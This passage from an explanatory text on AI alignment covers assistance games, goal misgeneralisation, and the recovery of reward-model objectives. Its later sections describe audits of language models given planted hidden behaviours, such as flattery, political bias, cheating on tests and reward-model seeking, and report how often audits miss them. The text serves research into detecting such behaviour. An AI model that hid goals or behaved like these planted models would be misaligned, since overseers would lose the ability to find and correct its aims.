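Nobody can yet solve assistance games exactly in general, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Until recently, researchers had tried only small games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. One neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

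People rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When somebody broke a block that the assistant had put in the wrong place, it often removed other wrong blocks by itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a model of the human. Models that assumed people make almost no mistakes completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded building houses. This worked because an assistant can see most of what a builder is doing, but it would be much harder to record enough of how people behave when they want career advice.

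Language-model agents face a simpler version of the problem whenever they decide whether to ask a question. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and acting on the right one is worth 10 and on the wrong one 0. Acting at once on the more likely meaning is worth 6 on average. If a question would settle the meaning but the interruption reduces the value to the user by 1, asking is worth 9. But if the user can correct a wrong action, and having to do so reduces the value by 2, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8, or 9.2, so the agent shouldn't ask.

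*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes this kind of calculation. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. An agent specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. The users were played by a language model. The agent used a different model to predict users' answers, which makes the test fairer, but real people may answer less clearly and lose patience sooner.

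Assistance games now work in much richer settings than in 2016, but the model of the human is still their weakest part. Developers still usually train chat assistants by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly.

### Goals that agree in training

The cheese maze showed that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right goal. The same researchers also trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. They published both results in 2022 as examples of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend.

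In training, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward, as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner did in the maze, so the scores couldn't show which goal the network had learned. Adding a few levels with the coin somewhere else may not help much, because if only one level in 100 is like this, a network that always runs to the end still earns at least 99 per cent of the reward.

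The CoinRun researchers found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a method that makes better use of such levels by training more often on those where the network falls furthest short of the best possible score. A network that runs to the corner of a maze falls furthest short when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those mazes. This works only if the training program can produce levels in which the two goals require different actions, and for a language model nobody has a list of all the pairs of goals that might do so.

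Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a similar problem into their lava world. Two sensors gave matching results for every square in training, but in the test some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Unlike an ordinary trained network, their robot kept track of both interpretations of its instructions, and it went to a target that both sensors identified.

### What a training signal rewards

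Developers often don't know exactly what they are rewarding. They usually train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a way to translate such a signal into plain words. It needs copies of the assistant saved at different points in training, and repeats these steps:

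1. It finds prompts where the objectives listed so far do worst at explaining the rewards.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and suggests objectives, such as "increase response length".
3. The program picks the suggestion that most improves the explanation.
4. It adds this objective to the list if other models can score answers from the description alone and the scores follow a regular trend over training.

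To check a finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new assistant on the listed objectives and scored it with the original reward model. It achieved over 90 per cent of the original assistant's reward. In a separate test, people picked which of four models gave answers most like the original assistant's. They chose the one trained on the list 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The lists therefore capture most of what the reward model scores, but people saw only a modest resemblance in the answers.

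They also studied a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the method's list of objectives included giving more specific advice, with a weight of 0.35, and being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, with a weight of 0.08. The method found a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 runs (58.8 per cent). Asking a language model to list the objectives in a single step never found any, while scoring answers against 15 objectives that people had chosen in advance found one in 44.1 per cent of runs.

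A small weight can matter a lot, so a list that explains 90 per cent of the reward may leave out the part a developer most needs to know. The method also describes the reward signal, not the goal a system learned from it. For CoinRun, a perfect description of the reward would be "get the coin", but the agent learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin was usually placed in training.

### Audits with a known answer

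Developers audit trained models to find out what objectives they pursue. Researchers can test whether audits work by giving a model a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find it. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

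Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make users emotionally attached. The models generally don't admit to these behaviours when asked. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any of them was right.

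| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and unusual prompts that it wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a helper model that wrote many unusual prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and records of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual prompts had the model continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the investigator had begun. They were useful only when a helper model wrote many of them. In about two thirds of the attempts in which the investigator could have used text-continuation prompts without a helper, it never used one.

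Tools for reading or altering internal activity helped less. On one group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On a second they made almost no difference, and on the other two they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points. The tool for honesty did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool correctly showed features connected with the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

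Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that an investigator can fail to reach the right answer even when a tool reveals the relevant evidence. Their investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

Even a correct answer in AuditBench names only a behaviour, such as flattering users, and not the goal behind it.

### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned goals?

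Researchers call models with planted behaviours *model organisms*, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. The results of an audit depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. In AuditBench, half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations.

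In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks in 61 small models using seven training methods. The quirks included a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read or alter internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to find was often not the one that made another easiest to find.

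Most researchers plant a behaviour by training a finished model a little further. When Szablewski and colleagues instead added the behaviour during a stage of the model's original training, it was often harder for auditing tools to detect. Unplanned goals presumably also arise during original training, which suggests that most audits of planted behaviours are too easy.

Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026) that some models built to test auditors may be too hard to audit, because planting a behaviour can damage a model. One model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car, could no longer explain its decision when asked, so auditors lost a source of evidence that a normal model would provide. The researchers also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that a tool that translates internal activity into words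 worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Wang and colleagues then trained models with medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of them. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat. They stress that these are correlations, so damage to the models may not have caused the differences. How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning was the best predictor of whether an auditor without internal tools would succeed, with a correlation of 0.79.

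We therefore can't correct the success rates from planted behaviours just by raising or lowering them. An unplanned goal may also be harder to recognise, because nobody has written a description of it for a judge to compare with the auditor's guesses. Chen and colleagues didn't plant the permissiveness they found, so it is closer to a real case. But that also meant they had no known correct answer to check against, and they relied on a language model to decide which objectives were misaligned.

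### What a failed search proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits find 58 per cent of hidden aims and never raise false alarms, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.42}{0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8} \approx 0.095,$$

or just under 10 per cent. If they find only 22 per cent, as they did for the hardest models in AuditBench, it falls to 16 per cent.

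Repeating an audit may help less than expected, because it may miss the same aims each time. Suppose an audit detects 22 per cent of hidden aims, and after it finds nothing, there is still a 16 per cent chance that the model has one. If ten independent audits all found nothing, that chance would fall to 2 per cent. But if the method always finds the same 22 per cent and misses the rest, the chance would still be 16 per cent after ten audits. Real audits are somewhere in between. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one model that was biased against laws regulating AI, it found the bias in only 1 of 16.

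A failed search is more informative if it used different methods. With the records from Petri, the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, but it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. A developer who ran both audits and found nothing would have better grounds for doubting that the model had either behaviour, but would learn much less about a goal that neither method was likely to reveal.
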